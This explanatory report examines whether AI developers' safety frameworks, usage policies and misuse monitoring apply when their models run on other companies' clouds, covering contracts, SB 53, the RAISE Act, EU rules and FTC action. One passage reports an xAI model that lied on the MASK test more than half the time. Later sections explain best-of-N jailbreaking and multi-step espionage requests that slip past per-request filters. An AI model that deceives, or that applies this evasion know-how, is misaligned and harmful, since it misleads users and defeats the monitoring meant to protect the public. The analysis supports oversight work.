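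Releasing a model only to a restricted group raises a milder version of the same problem. Microsoft's first Astra customers were a limited group, and such a restriction is only as effective as the vetting by whichever company admits the customers. The Preparedness Framework lists identity checks and gradual release as possible safeguards but does not cover how a host should apply them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

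Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets out protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. The main check in version 2.0, from February 2025, required a governance body to approve a model's safety case, the written argument that it is safe enough, before "general availability". Version 3.1 added a glossary and a section on governance and raised the security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, criticised the governance section as thin and the framework for still relying on Google's internal judgement.

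For Gemini on Google's own cloud, this raises few of the problems that OpenAI has. But Google also sells Gemini for installation in customers' own data centres, including some with no internet connection. A safety case that depends on Google monitoring live traffic would not apply to such a site. Google would have to base the case on other things, such as the model's refusals and how Google chooses its customers.

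Meta's position is simpler because it has published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that reached its high-risk threshold and would stop developing one that reached its critical threshold. Nearly all the protection has to come from the decision whether to release, because once the weights are public, any cloud host can run the model, and Meta cannot require a filter or take the model back. The assumption about release decisions and service safeguards fits this case best.

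xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 allows for tiered access, with fuller versions of its Grok models going to trusted parties and partners. The firmer evidence about hosts comes from a contract. In its terms for models on Foundry, Microsoft makes the use of Grok subject to xAI's acceptable use policy and names xAI as an "intended third-party beneficiary". xAI can therefore enforce the policy against a Foundry customer although the customer's agreement is with Microsoft. This is a real legal right, but it concerns how customers behave. It does not oblige Microsoft to run the filters or make the risk assessments described in xAI's framework.

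METR, which evaluates frontier models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the twelve. At the time of the comparison, a business using a Mistral model through a cloud host had no equivalent framework from Mistral to rely on.

### What hosts promise about models they did not train

Amazon's framework has the clearest scope, since it covers only Amazon's own models. Amazon promises not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and the automation of AI research without appropriate safeguards. The framework does not require Amazon to evaluate Claude and GPT models against those thresholds before offering them on Bedrock, even though they may be more capable than anything Amazon has trained. AWS does check Bedrock traffic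 for abuse, but under its service rules and its arrangements with developers rather than the framework.

Google's framework also appears to cover only Google's own models. Google DeepMind says the framework is meant to keep "our most advanced AI models" reliable and thoroughly tested, and the evaluations it describes are all of Google's models. When Google runs and sells Anthropic's Claude through its Agent Platform, the framework does not obviously require Google to repeat Anthropic's assessment or check that Anthropic's safeguards are working.

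Microsoft covers the subject in two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's, aims to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, and leaves less capable ones to Microsoft's broader governance programme. That programme includes the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the revised standard applies across the models, platforms and applications "we develop and deploy". Lagonsin (2026) noted in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* that the standard also sets separate requirements for when Microsoft builds a system and when it deploys one.

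That distinction is the closest the hosts' policies come to a rule for hosted models. Microsoft operates the GPT models in Foundry, so it deploys them in the ordinary sense, and the standard should apply. It is less certain that the frontier framework would also require a full Microsoft risk assessment for a model like Astra. Even if it did, Microsoft would be applying its own requirements, which might be stricter than OpenAI's in some respects and looser in others. Claude in Foundry is a different case because Anthropic operates it.

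The table compares the texts. A blank in the last column means that the policy does not specify any safeguards for models on another company's cloud, though the host may still run some.

| Developer and document | How it describes deployment or scope | Mention of hosts | Safeguards said to apply on a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | "All publicly deployed models", for its Risk Reports | None since the old clause went | |
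| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "Any new or updated deployment"; no definition | None | |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Models "deployed externally"; no definition | None, but protections must reflect the "distribution strategy" | |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Google's own models; version 2.0 tied approval to "general availability" | None in version 2.0 | |
| xAI, risk management framework of August 2025 | Tiered access for different users | Partners, as possible recipients of fuller access | The usage policy on Foundry, through Microsoft's terms |
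| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard | Models, platforms and applications "we develop and deploy" | Separate requirements for building and deploying | Microsoft's own requirements |
| Amazon, frontier model framework | "Frontier models developed by Amazon" | Other developers' models fall outside it | |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals to governments, covers companies that OpenAI's own frameworks leave out. It distinguishes developers from "inference providers", the services that host and run AI models, and from the organisations that offer those models to end users. It recommends that governments require each of them to secure the systems it controls. AWS would then have its own duty to secure the systems it controls when it runs a GPT model on Bedrock. For now, any such duty has to come from existing law or from the contracts between the companies.

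## What the public cloud contracts say

A company that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock accepts Anthropic's usage policy as part of a contract, and Anthropic can enforce that policy against the company. The public contracts give the customer no matching right to hold Anthropic or AWS to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The agreements between developers and hosts are mostly secret and could contain commitments that the public contracts lack.

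### Two contracts for one model

AWS runs Claude on Bedrock and bills customers for it, but Anthropic is the seller. AWS's page of model licences, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, includes an August 2025 version of the customer's agreement with Anthropic. The customer therefore has a contract with each company.

The contract with Anthropic incorporates the usage policy and a list of the countries where Anthropic offers its services. Customers must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the model. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer, or one of the customer's users, is breaking the policy. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but it does not have to give the customer time to fix the problem first. If someone sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy, the customer must defend the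 claim and cover the cost, and the contract's usual cap on damages does not apply.

The AWS Service Terms (AWS, 2026) require anyone who uses another company's model on Bedrock to agree to that company's terms. AWS also has its own acceptable use policy (AWS, 2021), which bans illegal activity and incitement to violence, among other things. Its responsible AI policy (AWS, 2025) bans deliberate disinformation and unauthorised impersonation, including when the customer uses a third-party model.

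Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers may use Claude on Bedrock only in compliance with AWS's policies, so breaking an AWS rule can also breach the contract with Anthropic. It is less clear that breaking Anthropic's usage policy breaches the contract with AWS. The AWS Customer Agreement (2026) allows immediate suspension for a material breach "of this Agreement", and AWS would have to argue that "this Agreement" includes the developer's terms. AWS may not need to argue this, because it can also suspend a customer whose use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, and it can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice.

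A developer's usage policy does not automatically apply to its model on Bedrock. AWS itself sells Mistral's models there, and the additional terms for them cover ownership, copyright claims and liability but include no usage policy from Mistral. Customers using these models therefore have only AWS's conduct rules to follow.

### Who looks for breaches

Anthropic's right to suspend a customer is of little use unless someone detects the breach, and monitoring on Bedrock falls mostly to AWS.

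AWS has described the scope of Bedrock's abuse detection inconsistently. A post on the AWS Public Sector Blog presents it as a way to prevent breaches of AWS's acceptable use policy, while a post on the AWS Security Blog also includes breaches of the developer's policy. The Service Terms allow AWS to look for violations of either company's rules, which confirms the broader description.

AWS rewrote this part of the Service Terms at least three times between May and September 2026. In the May 11 version, AWS mentioned only automated detection. By June 1, it had reserved the right to store prompts and answers to look for violations, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. In the June 9 version, customers of certain models agreed that AWS could review their prompts and answers after detecting a possible violation. For some Anthropic models, they also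 had to consent to AWS sending their content to Anthropic for abuse detection. In the September 1 version, AWS deleted the clause on sending content to Anthropic but kept its own right of review, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

AWS now has the contractual power to investigate breaches of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic mostly does not. But the terms do not require AWS to investigate, and AWS does not promise customers that it will find violations, tell Anthropic about them or suspend anyone.

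Anthropic gets much less information. AWS's terms let it tell a developer about a customer's use of the developer's model, but not share the content. A September 2024 version of Anthropic's Bedrock contract specified that Anthropic received notices about how much a customer was using the service and about harmful content the customer had submitted. The August 2025 version omits this, so customers can no longer tell from their contract with Anthropic whether AWS sends such notices, though AWS's own terms allow them.

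In June 2026 AWS also added a right to tell Anthropic when requests carry metadata from Anthropic products such as Claude Code (ConductAtlas, 2026). The stated purpose is to measure each product's usage. That might help Anthropic with sales, but it would rarely reveal misuse.

These contracts are binding, but they change too quickly to be treated as permanent. By October 2026 ConductAtlas had captured 26 versions of the Service Terms. AWS can change its Customer Agreement and policies by posting a new version, while most changes Anthropic makes to its Bedrock terms take effect only after 30 days.

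### Why customers cannot rely on the safety framework

Neither Anthropic's contract for Bedrock nor AWS's terms for the service mention the Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer might still argue that the policy is part of the agreement, especially if they chose Claude because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

Anthropic's contract makes that argument difficult. It has a standard integration clause, which makes the written terms the whole agreement and replaces any other understanding. The agreement includes the usage policy, the regions policy, the data processing terms, the price list and any other document the terms incorporate, but the terms do not incorporate the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also provides the service "as is", without a warranty. AWS has a similar integration clause, and its own disclaimer extends to third-party content.

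A customer who discovered that a classifier described in Anthropic's safety documents had never run on Bedrock would struggle to sue either company for breach of contract on that ground alone. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platform, and AWS requires customers to settle disputes with a third-party seller directly with that seller. If the classifier had failed because of an installation mistake, each company could cite its clause and refer the customer to the other. Disputes with Anthropic also go to arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin, which is usually private, so outsiders might never hear of them.

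Buying directly from Anthropic would probably not improve the customer's position. The Bedrock contract looks like a lightly adapted version of Anthropic's general commercial terms, and it still refers to Anthropic API keys, the credentials that direct customers use. OpenAI's direct contract is similar. The *Business Terms* incorporate OpenAI's usage policies, and none of the sixteen sections of the *Service terms* (2026), which cover subjects from voice to financial products, mentions the Preparedness Framework.

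There are reasonable arguments for leaving safety frameworks out of customer contracts. The frameworks address catastrophes that would mostly harm the public, so customers are an odd choice to enforce them. Developers would also have an incentive to promise less if every business customer could sue over the wording. The weakness of the present arrangement is that the contracts do not make anyone else responsible for enforcement either.

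### GPT models and the other two clouds

OpenAI's models reach Bedrock customers under two arrangements. AWS sells the gpt-oss models itself and attaches OpenAI's licence and usage policy for each one. More capable models are for sale on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software. The listing *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* names OpenAI as the seller and requires buyers to accept OpenAI's licence, so the customer has a contract with OpenAI even though AWS runs the model. That licence probably includes OpenAI's usage policies, as OpenAI's direct contract does, because OpenAI would have little reason to give Bedrock customers more freedom.

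Google's arrangement for Claude resembles the one on Bedrock. The terms Anthropic issued in March 2024 for customers of Vertex AI, the Google service through which it then sold Claude, are also a contract between Anthropic and the customer (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic applies the same supplementary rules to both hosts. The customer must follow Google's policies. Anthropic takes no responsibility for Google's platform and cannot see what is in the customer's account.

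In Microsoft's Foundry, the contract terms depend on the model. Anthropic sells and operates Claude there, so the customer's relationship with Anthropic is close to that of a direct buyer. Microsoft sells GPT models in Foundry as its own service, under its own product terms and code of conduct for AI services. OpenAI's direct contract applies to what customers buy from OpenAI, and its service terms have no section for models that another company runs. OpenAI's usage policy would bind a Foundry customer only if Microsoft wrote it into the customer's agreement, as Microsoft has done with xAI's policy for Grok.

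### One breach on three clouds

A political consultancy might use a model to write thousands of campaign messages, each aimed at a small group of voters. The developer's usage policy might forbid this even if the host's rules do not. For example, the AWS terms of Twelve Labs, which sells video models on Bedrock, ban campaign material targeted at specific demographics.

If the consultancy uses Claude on Bedrock, it breaches its contract with Anthropic. AWS is best placed to find out, because the messages pass through its systems and it may check them against Anthropic's policy. But AWS's detectors may not look for political messaging. A single message would look much like ordinary marketing copy, and the volume might not stand out among business customers. Anthropic could ask the consultancy about its use, but would need a reason to ask. AWS can suspend the account. Anthropic also has the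 right to suspend it, but presumably needs AWS to do so.

If the consultancy used Google-managed Claude, Google would run the service, but the consultancy would again be answerable to Anthropic. Anthropic recommends that these customers keep logs, and it could ask to see them, but a customer knowingly breaking the rules might not have kept any.

Anthropic operates the Claude in Foundry service and reviews flagged prompts, so it can check the messages against its own policy and cut off the customer itself. It therefore does not depend on the host in the same way.

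A consultancy using a GPT model in Foundry might not be in breach of anything, because it has not agreed to OpenAI's rule unless Microsoft's terms include it. Without that rule in its terms, Microsoft could see the messages but would have no contractual reason to object. OpenAI, which would object, could not see them.

| Model and service | Is the customer in breach? | Who can see the messages? | Who can cut off the customer? |
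|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Yes, of its contract with Anthropic | AWS | AWS; Anthropic presumably through AWS |
| GPT on Bedrock | Yes, if OpenAI's licence includes the rule | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Yes, of its contract with Anthropic | Google | Google; Anthropic presumably through Google |
| Claude in Foundry | Yes, of its contract with Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
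| GPT in Foundry | Only if Microsoft's terms include the rule | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The gap is narrower than this example suggests, because hosts and developers both prohibit the worst uses. A customer who tried to develop a biological weapon on any of these services would break the host's terms as well as the developer's, and the host would have its own reasons to act. The developer's policy makes the most difference for legal conduct that the host allows.

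Making the developer a beneficiary of the host's contract, as Microsoft did for xAI, is only a partial solution because it does not help the developer find out when a customer breaks the policy.

### What is known about the agreements between companies

Any duty AWS has to run Anthropic's filters, pass on warnings or suspend customers at Anthropic's request would probably be in the agreement between the two companies. That agreement is not public, but customer terms contain some clues about what such agreements can include.

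The clearest clause comes from Writer, a smaller developer with models on Bedrock. In its Bedrock licence, published by AWS, Writer says it "may require that AWS suspend" a customer who breaks its rules. Writer would be very unlikely to tell customers this unless AWS had agreed to it. Anthropic's equivalent clause states only that Anthropic may suspend access, without explaining how. Anthropic is a far more important supplier to AWS, so AWS has probably given it at least as much as it gave Writer, but this is a guess based on bargaining power that the text does not confirm.

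The AWS clause on sending content to Anthropic covered only certain Anthropic models, which suggests that Anthropic had made data sharing a condition of supplying them. This is evidence that a developer can get a safety measure into a host's customer terms. It is weaker evidence of a standing duty, since AWS removed the clause less than three months later.

More is known about the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2025, the companies announced that a revised agreement would give Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. For those later models, the companies added the words "with appropriate safety guardrails".

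This is a rare public reference to safety in an agreement between a developer and a host, but the announcement did not define the guardrails or specify which company would decide whether they were appropriate. They could be OpenAI's safeguards, Microsoft's own or something the companies had yet to negotiate. The condition also related to models after AGI, so it gives little indication of how Microsoft must run the GPT models it sells now.

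In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI's enterprise platform, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Models, Codex, and Managed Agents Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*. Microsoft considered going to court to enforce its own rights under the agreement, TechWyse reported, citing the *Financial Times*. Microsoft and OpenAI instead renegotiated in April. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. These commercial changes do not show whether the condition about guardrails survived.

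Outsiders might have learned more from a lawsuit. Companies that sue over a contract usually have to show a judge the relevant clauses, and some of that material becomes public. But the dispute would have been about who could sell OpenAI's models, so the safety terms might have stayed sealed or never come up. Securities filings are also limited, because companies write them to inform investors about money and business risk, and US rules let companies black out sensitive parts of the contracts they attach. A filing is more likely to show the size of an investment than how quickly a host must install a new classifier.

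Any agreement between AWS and Anthropic is secret, so public documents cannot settle whether AWS has a safety duty. AWS's public terms do not include one, but a customer contract is not where AWS would normally record its obligations to Anthropic. A developer's general assurance does not establish an enforceable duty either. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its partners "must implement equivalent security controls", it may have been describing a contract term, a technical requirement for receiving the model or its own expectations.

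Even if a clause were confirmed, outsiders would still need to know what counts as compliance, whether Anthropic can inspect AWS's systems, how long AWS has to fix a problem, and what Anthropic can do if it doesn't. The two companies could also amend the clause, or agree not to enforce it, without telling anyone. Developers and hosts could answer most of these questions without revealing prices or technical secrets by publishing only the safety clauses or letting an independent auditor read them and report. Until they do, a customer can show its own obligation to Anthropic to follow the usage policy, but not what AWS owes Anthropic in return for the right to run Claude.

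## When the law makes a published commitment enforceable

California can enforce a developer's safety framework, but customers can't do so through their cloud contracts. Since January 1, 2026, state law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. That duty applies to a developer's models wherever they run, so it almost certainly covers Claude on Bedrock. But the state can enforce only what the developer chose to write, and in Anthropic's case the enforceable document is probably not the Responsible Scaling Policy.

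### California's duty to follow a framework

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models.

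The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and incident response. Distribution through other companies is not one of the ten. The law doesn't set the level of any threshold or list safeguards that every developer must use. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Senator Scott Wiener, who led the bill, said it would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable.

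Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law does not explain how to count violations. If a promised filter were missing from Bedrock for six months, that might be one violation or one for every day, and whether the penalty mattered would largely depend on which count applied. The federal government used an export-control order to take a model off a cloud in June 2026, but the law gives the Attorney General no express power to do the same.

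### Whether handing a model to a host is deployment

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with ...", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

On a plain reading, giving Claude to AWS is deployment. AWS is a separate company that copies the model onto its own machines and runs it there to sell access. Anthropic could argue that AWS is only its distributor and that the third parties are AWS's customers. Deployment would then happen a little later, when those customers could first call the model.

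A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. If deployment happens when the host receives the weights, the report is due before the public launch. The exception probably covers a host that receives a model early just to test it, but probably not one that serves it to the public, as Microsoft did with an early GPT-4 in India.

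The duty to comply with the framework does not use the word "deploy", so less depends on how that word is defined. The framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and Claude is still Anthropic's model when AWS runs it. Even if a court decided that only AWS deploys Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic would still have to follow its framework there.

The law is less clear about the host's own obligations. A company that only runs other companies' models is not a frontier developer, because it has not trained a frontier model, but Google trains Gemini and is almost certainly one. The rule on transparency reports applies when "a frontier developer" deploys "a new frontier model", and does not specify that the developer must have trained the model. Read literally, the rule would require Google to publish a report on each new Claude model it offers. The legislature probably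 did not intend this, because the report has to summarise assessments made under the developer's own framework, and Google's framework appears to cover only Google's models.

The incident-reporting rules have a more practical gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of its models within 15 days of discovering it, but for most Claude models on Bedrock, AWS can see the traffic and Anthropic can't. Anthropic's 15 days would not start until it found out about the incident. AWS could report the incident to the state, as any member of the public can, but if it is not a frontier developer, it has no duty to.

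### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy and has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and other legal requirements. In version 3.4 of the scaling policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" there in the plain sense of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53's threshold is much lower, and a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people could meet it.

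The compliance framework is therefore the document a court would most likely read, but its public descriptions don't establish whether it mentions clouds. Anthropic's summary covers risks, capability tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response, but not cloud hosts. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, reproduces the changelog. The three revisions up to July 2026 changed risk tiers and terminology, and none of the entries concerns cloud hosts. If the framework has a passage on partner clouds, it has probably been there since the first version in December 2025. Readers can't easily check, because Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the framework's website.

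The old clause on third-party environments might have moved into a compliance document. Zhu found that Anthropic's commitments on security audits moved there from the scaling policy when version 3.0 replaced version 2.2, and that the announcement did not connect the two. Nothing in Anthropic's summary suggests that the third-party clause moved too, but its removal from the scaling policy doesn't prove that Anthropic abandoned it.

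If the compliance framework describes safeguards for Anthropic's frontier models in general and never mentions hosts, its silence can be read in the same two ways as the scaling policy's. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the scaling policy, while a judge would interpret the compliance framework, in a case brought by someone outside the company.

The Attorney General could also argue that the scaling policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", which SB 53 defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The policy fits that definition fairly well. Anthropic would reply that the law requires one framework, that it has published one, and that the scaling policy addresses different, more extreme risks. I would not expect a court to decide the question solely on what Anthropic calls the policy, but Anthropic has taken care to keep the two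 documents separate.

OpenAI's position is easier to assess because its Frontier Governance Framework ties protections to a model's "distribution strategy". The Attorney General could reasonably ask OpenAI how it took account of Bedrock and Foundry.

### False statements and rewritten promises

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, in any document. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about complying with their frameworks. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report under its voluntary policy that its biological-weapons classifiers ran on every cloud, and they did not, the Attorney General could pursue the statement without showing that the policy was binding. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

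SB 53 also limits what developers may redact from the documents it requires. Anthropic's scaling policy lets it redact passages to honour contracts with third parties. SB 53 allows redactions to protect the developer's own trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it does not list promises of confidentiality to a third party such as AWS. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years. However, these rules have no effect on information about hosts that a developer leaves out of its framework altogether.

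Developers can still rewrite their frameworks. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, but it does not have to list what it changed. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from seven companies and checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision. A reader could not fully identify 64 per cent of the 392 changes from that account, and changes that weakened a commitment were harder to spot than changes that strengthened one. Language models did much of the coding and no other person coded independently, so the exact figures are uncertain. For hosted models, the risk is that a developer could delete a promise about partner clouds without mentioning the deletion in its published justification.

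The share of unidentified changes did not fall after SB 53 took effect, going from 60 per cent to 67 per cent. This is weak evidence about the law because Zhu had only three revisions from before it and five from after. One of those five was Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy, which the company keeps outside SB 53.

A developer can also read its framework narrowly. According to modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI adopted a rule in 2025 against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. A developer could similarly argue that its framework does not cover a model served through another company's cloud. The Attorney General could challenge that argument under SB 53,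 which was not possible in 2025.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it close to California's law, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a few important differences.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. "Operating" can describe Claude running on AWS's machines, regardless of who deployed it. This wording widens the range of models covered but not the range of companies, because the duty to publish safety protocols still falls on large frontier developers, and the Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model.

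New York's Department of Financial Services could issue a rule specifying what a developer must do about hosts. The amended Act gives the department broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk notes that a new office in the department will enforce parts of the Act and that the state's Attorney General will enforce others.

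Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An agency that buys Claude through Bedrock may have its main contract with AWS, in which case the contract exception would not clearly apply.

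In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties. Developers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, and so have Amazon, Google and Microsoft (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The wording of the code's safety chapter fits hosted models better than California's does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes a commitment to safety measures that are appropriate "along the entire model lifecycle", and another to protect both models and "physical infrastructure". A model on sale through Bedrock is still in its lifecycle, so a developer that protected it only on its own service would struggle to claim compliance. The hosts' signatures add less than they seem to, because Amazon signed as a company with its own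 models, which doesn't obviously make it responsible for Claude.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can demand information, examine models and order recalls from August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the rules began, so the 2026 date applies to them. Signatories to the code must also send the Commission's AI Office each update to their frameworks within five business days, so European officials can track changes that the public might miss.

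### When a claim about safeguards could be deceptive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI-specific law because it has a general power to stop deceptive business practices. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported in September that the agency was investigating both companies amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. The FTC subpoenaed both in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

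Curi (2026) first reported the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for Axios, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays her source's account that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to "third-party AI organizations". These details don't mention either company's cloud sales, but if the third parties include cloud hosts, the agency could compare what a developer advertised with what the host was running.

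Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. Suppose a developer advertised that it reviewed stored traffic for misuse on every cloud. That would be false for Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, because AWS stores no prompts or answers to review. If a bank had chosen Bedrock partly because of the advertisement, the FTC would have a strong case. Under Anthropic's contract, the written terms are the whole agreement, but that clause would not stop the FTC, which is not a party to the contract.

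Real claims tend to be harder to challenge as deceptive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a planned Anthropic product with "equivalent controls" for direct customers and those who buy through a cloud partner. Announcing a plan isn't deceptive merely because the work is unfinished, but it could be deceptive for Anthropic to sell the controls as already working on Bedrock when they were not. "Equivalent" also leaves room for AWS to run a different system that catches the same misuse.

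Anthropic's 2025 statement that offline monitoring operated in all environments, "with some technical implementation differences", is legally safer still because it warns readers that the monitoring varies. The warning would not help if nobody did the monitoring on one cloud. A framework that never mentions clouds is the hardest to challenge, because the FTC would have to show that the omission made something else in it misleading. Both the FTC's power and SB 53's ban on false statements therefore give developers a reason to say little about partner clouds.

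### Who answers for a host's mistake

The reported FTC subpoenas gather evidence and are not a finding that either company deceived anyone. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so courts can't have tested it. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its text does not settle the most important question for hosted models.

Suppose a developer's compliance framework promised a particular filter on all its models, and a host botched an update that left the filter off for a month. The developer might have had a contract requiring the filter but no way to see that it was missing. SB 53 has no exception for a contractor's failure, and its good-faith defence protects statements, not a failure to comply. On the wording alone, the developer could owe the penalty while the host owed nothing. A court might accept that a developer complies by taking reasonable steps to make the host run the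 filter, but it would then have to examine the developer's private agreement with the host to see what those steps were.

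## Which deployment safeguards run on the clouds

According to the companies' service documentation, Claude Fable 5 and its successors have two main safeguards on every large cloud. A live filter checks each request, and a slower review searches up to a month of stored traffic for misuse that the filter missed. The company that does the review varies by cloud, and some large customers are temporarily exempt from review.

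Outsiders can check some of this documentation. If AWS states that Bedrock refuses Fable requests from customers who forbid storage, anyone with an account can test this. Nobody outside AWS can easily check how good its detectors are, or how often its staff review what the detectors flag.

### Why the rules follow the model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became the first Covered Models on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic has since added the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. Anthropic says its policies for these models "follow the model", including onto third-party clouds. By default, prompts and answers must be kept for at least 30 days so that automated systems can search them for harmful content. Zero data retention, under which nobody stores prompts or answers after a request finishes, is normally unavailable. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode customers'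 existing zero-retention agreements.

These rules are more specific than the old third-party environments clause, which only required Anthropic to document how its models would meet its criteria on a partner's cloud. They are also easier to change, because Anthropic sets them on a support page.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why a live filter is not enough. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had a 1 in 500 chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 500 would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A filter that judges each request separately would miss the pattern, but a reviewer with stored traffic could see that the same account had sent 500 near-copies.

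Espionage and data extortion are harder to spot. An attacker might ask the model to map a network, then write a login script, then summarise a folder of documents. Each request could be ordinary IT work, so the filter might flag none of them. Someone would probably have to read the requests together to recognise the plan.

This is a good argument for storing traffic, but not for any particular length of time. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic has never argued that detection requires 30 days specifically. AWS's wording is also looser, since it promises to keep Fable traffic for "up to" 30 days, while Anthropic requires storage for "at least" 30.

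### The live filter

The evidence that Fable's live filter runs on Bedrock is fairly good. In its launch post, AWS told Bedrock customers that the filter diverts harmful prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and explained the billing. Customers pay Opus prices for diverted requests, and if the filter is triggered partway through a conversation, the price changes at that point. AWS would have little reason to publish these billing rules if the filter did not run on Bedrock. According to Forrester, Anthropic says the filter diverts requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

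It is less certain that the filter on Bedrock is as strict or as up to date as Anthropic's own. A customer could partly check this by sending the same borderline prompts through both services and comparing the results.

The diversion also leaves a small gap in the stored record. In June, AWS stated that when Opus 4.8 answered a request that Fable's filter had declined, the answer fell under the rules for Opus 4.8, so AWS neither kept nor shared it. The original request presumably stayed on file as Fable traffic. If so, a reviewer could see what a suspicious user had asked for, but not the older model's answer.

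### What changed on Bedrock

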